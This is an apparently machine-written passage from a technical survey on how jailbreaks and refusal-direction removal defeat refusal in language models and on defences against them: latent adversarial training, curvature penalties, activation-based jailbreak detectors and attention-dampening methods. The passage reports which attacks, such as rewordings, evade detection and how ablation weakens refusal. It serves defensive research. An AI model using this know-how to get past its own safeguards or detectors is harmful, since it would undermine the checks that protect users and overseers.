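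Training a model to withstand disturbances to its activations does not necessarily spread refusal across more directions. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of Llama-2 7B. The researchers computed the singular values of the activation differences between harmful and harmless prompts in 100 pairs. In the version trained with worst-case disturbances to its activations, the first two directions accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation, compared with 54 per cent in the original model. After the researchers removed each model's own refusal direction, this version refused 17 per cent of harmful requests and the original refused 20 per cent. That difference is within the margin of error, but the training clearly gave no protection against removing the direction. The third version, trained with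 disturbed embeddings, refused 38 per cent, and its activation differences were slightly less concentrated than the original's.

Labunets changed the concentration more directly by varying how refusals begin. If the most common first token starts a share f of the refusals in the training data, the matrix of first-token targets has a stable rank of 1/f. The stable rank is 1 if every refusal starts with the same token and 4 if refusals are split equally among four first tokens. In OLMo 2 1B, the varied openings that spread out the gradients were also associated with less damage to refusal when Labunets removed a single direction.

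This is a better test of the geometry than most defences, because the training didn't include any attacks. If removing one direction works because refusal is concentrated along it, spreading refusal out should make the removal less effective, and it did. An explanation based only on the amount of safety training wouldn't predict that wording matters. However, the result comes from one small model, and a prompt can't remove a direction as cleanly as intervening on the activations can.

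### Flattening the boundary

If universal perturbations depend on a curved boundary, penalizing curvature directly should make a network more robust. Adversarial training flattens the boundary but also moves it, so it can't show the effect of curvature alone. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues tried a direct penalty, which they call CURE, in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018).

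Their theory concerns the network's *loss*, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes, g its gradient at the photograph, and ν its largest second derivative in any direction. If a quadratic function describes the loss well near the photograph, the minimal perturbation r satisfies

‖r‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

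With ‖g‖ = c = 1, the guaranteed distance is nearly 1 when ν is close to 0, but only 0.5 when ν is 4 and 0.25 when ν is 24. One photograph can therefore be much easier to attack than another with the same loss and gradient, because its loss steepens faster.

Penalising all the second derivatives would be expensive, so CURE compares the gradient at the photograph with the gradient a short step away:

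penalty = ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here ℓ is the loss, h is the length of the step, and z is a unit vector built from the signs of the gradient. Training penalises changes in the gradient over that step. Unlike adversarial training, this method never trains the network on labelled perturbed photographs.

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 classified none of the attacked photographs correctly when each pixel could change by up to 8 levels out of 255. CURE raised accuracy on the attacked photographs to 36.3 per cent, and adversarial training raised it to 43.7 per cent, but CURE lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 94.9 to 81.2 per cent. On a larger network, an attack that uses no gradients did no better than the gradient-based one, so CURE hadn't merely hidden the gradients from the attacker.

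This is good evidence that reducing curvature causes some of the robustness, but it is less clear which curvature matters. Theorem 2 concerns a boundary that bends towards a photograph as one moves sideways. CURE steps roughly in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so it also penalises steepening of the loss on the way to the boundary, which can happen even if the boundary is flat. The overall size of the second derivatives fell during training, so the sideways bend may well have shrunk, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The attacks were also specific to each photograph, whereas a direct test of Theorem 2 would compute universal perturbations before and after applying the penalty.

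No study published by late 2026 appears to have applied a curvature penalty to refusal. In principle, researchers could compare the gradient of the refusal score F at a template token's activation with its gradient a short distance away, and train the model to keep the two similar. Refusal directions seem to act mostly like shared normals, and a fixed vector can still easily cross a flat boundary with a shared normal, so flattening should give little protection against universal suffixes. If it gave a lot, that would be evidence against the flat picture of refusal, unless the penalty had also increased the margins.

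### Detecting an attack by its geometry

An attack that exploits a particular geometric feature may leave a recognisable trace. Fawzi and colleagues built a detector that uses the sign of the decision boundary's mean curvature, which usually flips when a minimal perturbation moves a photograph across the boundary. For large networks, they estimated the mean from random directions at the photograph itself instead of at the nearest boundary point. With the best threshold, the detector distinguished original from perturbed photographs with more than 95 per cent accuracy on GoogLeNet. They also used the curvature to recover the original labels of perturbed photographs, and succeeded 92 per cent of the time on GoogLeNet and 74 per cent on VGG-19.

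This success is fairly strong evidence for the geometric account, because the detector is based on a measured asymmetry in the boundary and needs no adversarial examples for training. But the perturbations it detected were very small. Its accuracy fell when Fawzi and colleagues made them two or five times as long, because the photograph then lay further from the boundary it had crossed. Universal perturbations are many times longer than minimal ones, so the detector would probably often miss them.

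Detectors for language models use directions instead of curvature. JBShield flags a prompt if its activations show both a "toxic" concept and a "jailbreak" concept, each measured at a single layer. Derya and Sunar (2026) re-examined JBShield on Llama 3 8B in *Revisiting JBShield* and built a replacement. The replacement records the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens, giving 15 numbers per prompt. It then measures how far these numbers are from those of ordinary harmless prompts and of plain harmful prompts, allowing for the normal spread in each group. A prompt that is far from both groups counts as a jailbreak.

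The replacement needs no examples of jailbreaks. On suffixes that evaded JBShield, it scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. At a threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of ordinary prompts, it caught 88 per cent of standard suffixes and all the requests disguised by a simple encoding, but only 58 per cent of those reworded by a second model. JBShield, which learns from examples of each kind of attack, caught 98 per cent of the suffixes and 77 per cent of the rewordings. Detectors of this kind can fail badly against attackers who adapt to them. The replacement held up much better than JBShield against such attackers but was not immune.

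(The printed formula for the refusal direction has the opposite sign from the one the plots imply. This doesn't affect the detector, because reversing all 15 numbers leaves the distances unchanged.)

The detector's success counts against the simplest geometric account, in which a suffix just moves a harmful prompt to where harmless prompts lie along the refusal direction. The detector would miss such a prompt because those 15 numbers would look harmless. In fact, the suffixes left cosines near zero at layer 18, between those of ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, and the activations moved back towards the harmful group by layer 32. This suggests that one direction at one layer doesn't capture the whole movement. Rewordings look more like harmless prompts, which may be why they escape detection more often.

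Unusual text could also explain much of the detection. The harmless test prompts were ordinary instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether harmless requests followed by gibberish would also be flagged. If they were, the detector would be responding to strange inputs rather than to a sign that the model had lost its tendency to refuse.

### Blocking the mechanism

A defence can also interrupt the process that the explanation describes. Ben-Tov and colleagues did this for hijacking, in which a suffix captures the template tokens' attention. Their method shrinks the user tokens' contributions to the template tokens through attention, reducing the 1 per cent with the highest attention scores to a tenth of their size. It can run on every prompt because it needs no retraining and doesn't need to know where a suffix begins.

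They tested it on 1,500 prompts with suffixes, chosen so that about 60 per cent of the attacks worked on each model. The cost in utility is the largest drop on two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of following instructions:

| Model | Attack success before, per cent | Attack success after, per cent | Largest drop in utility, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 2B | 60.0 | 9.3 | 2.2 |
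| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 16.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 | 23.7 | 1.6 |

The method cuts attack success by more than half and barely affects ordinary use, which supports the attention account. But like the knockout experiment, it acts on the whole displacement, so the result isn't evidence for the refusal direction over other explanations. It would help to know whether the attacks that still succeed are the ones that keep a large push. The test also covers only one family of suffix attacks, and jailbreaks in ordinary language may not depend on unusually strong attention.

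To test the push along the refusal direction by itself, Yu and colleagues took successful attacks on three models, including suffixes, rewordings, optimised readable text and handwritten jailbreaks. While the model replied, they reset only the component of its activations along the refusal direction to the average for plain harmful requests. Nearly all the attacks stopped working, even though the rest of the displacement stayed in place.

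This intervention supports the geometric account more clearly than the others do. If the orthogonal shift were enough to jailbreak the model, resetting the push would not have restored refusal. The result doesn't show what causes the push, which for suffixes could well be hijacking. Resetting is also not a practical defence, because resetting harmless prompts to the same value would probably make the model refuse them too. Because Yu and colleagues used an average, some prompts ended up further towards refusal than they were before the attack.

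*TERM* (2026) offers weaker support. Its defence adjusts the residual stream according to the model's uncertainty, without using the refusal direction. A refusal direction computed afterwards on Llama 3.1 8B showed that the defence had moved prompts with adversarial suffixes towards refusal, and harmless prompts that sound dangerous away from it. This agreement is encouraging because the defence wasn't designed to produce it. But activations tend to move along this direction whenever a model becomes more likely to refuse, so the movement could be a result of the restored refusals rather than their cause.
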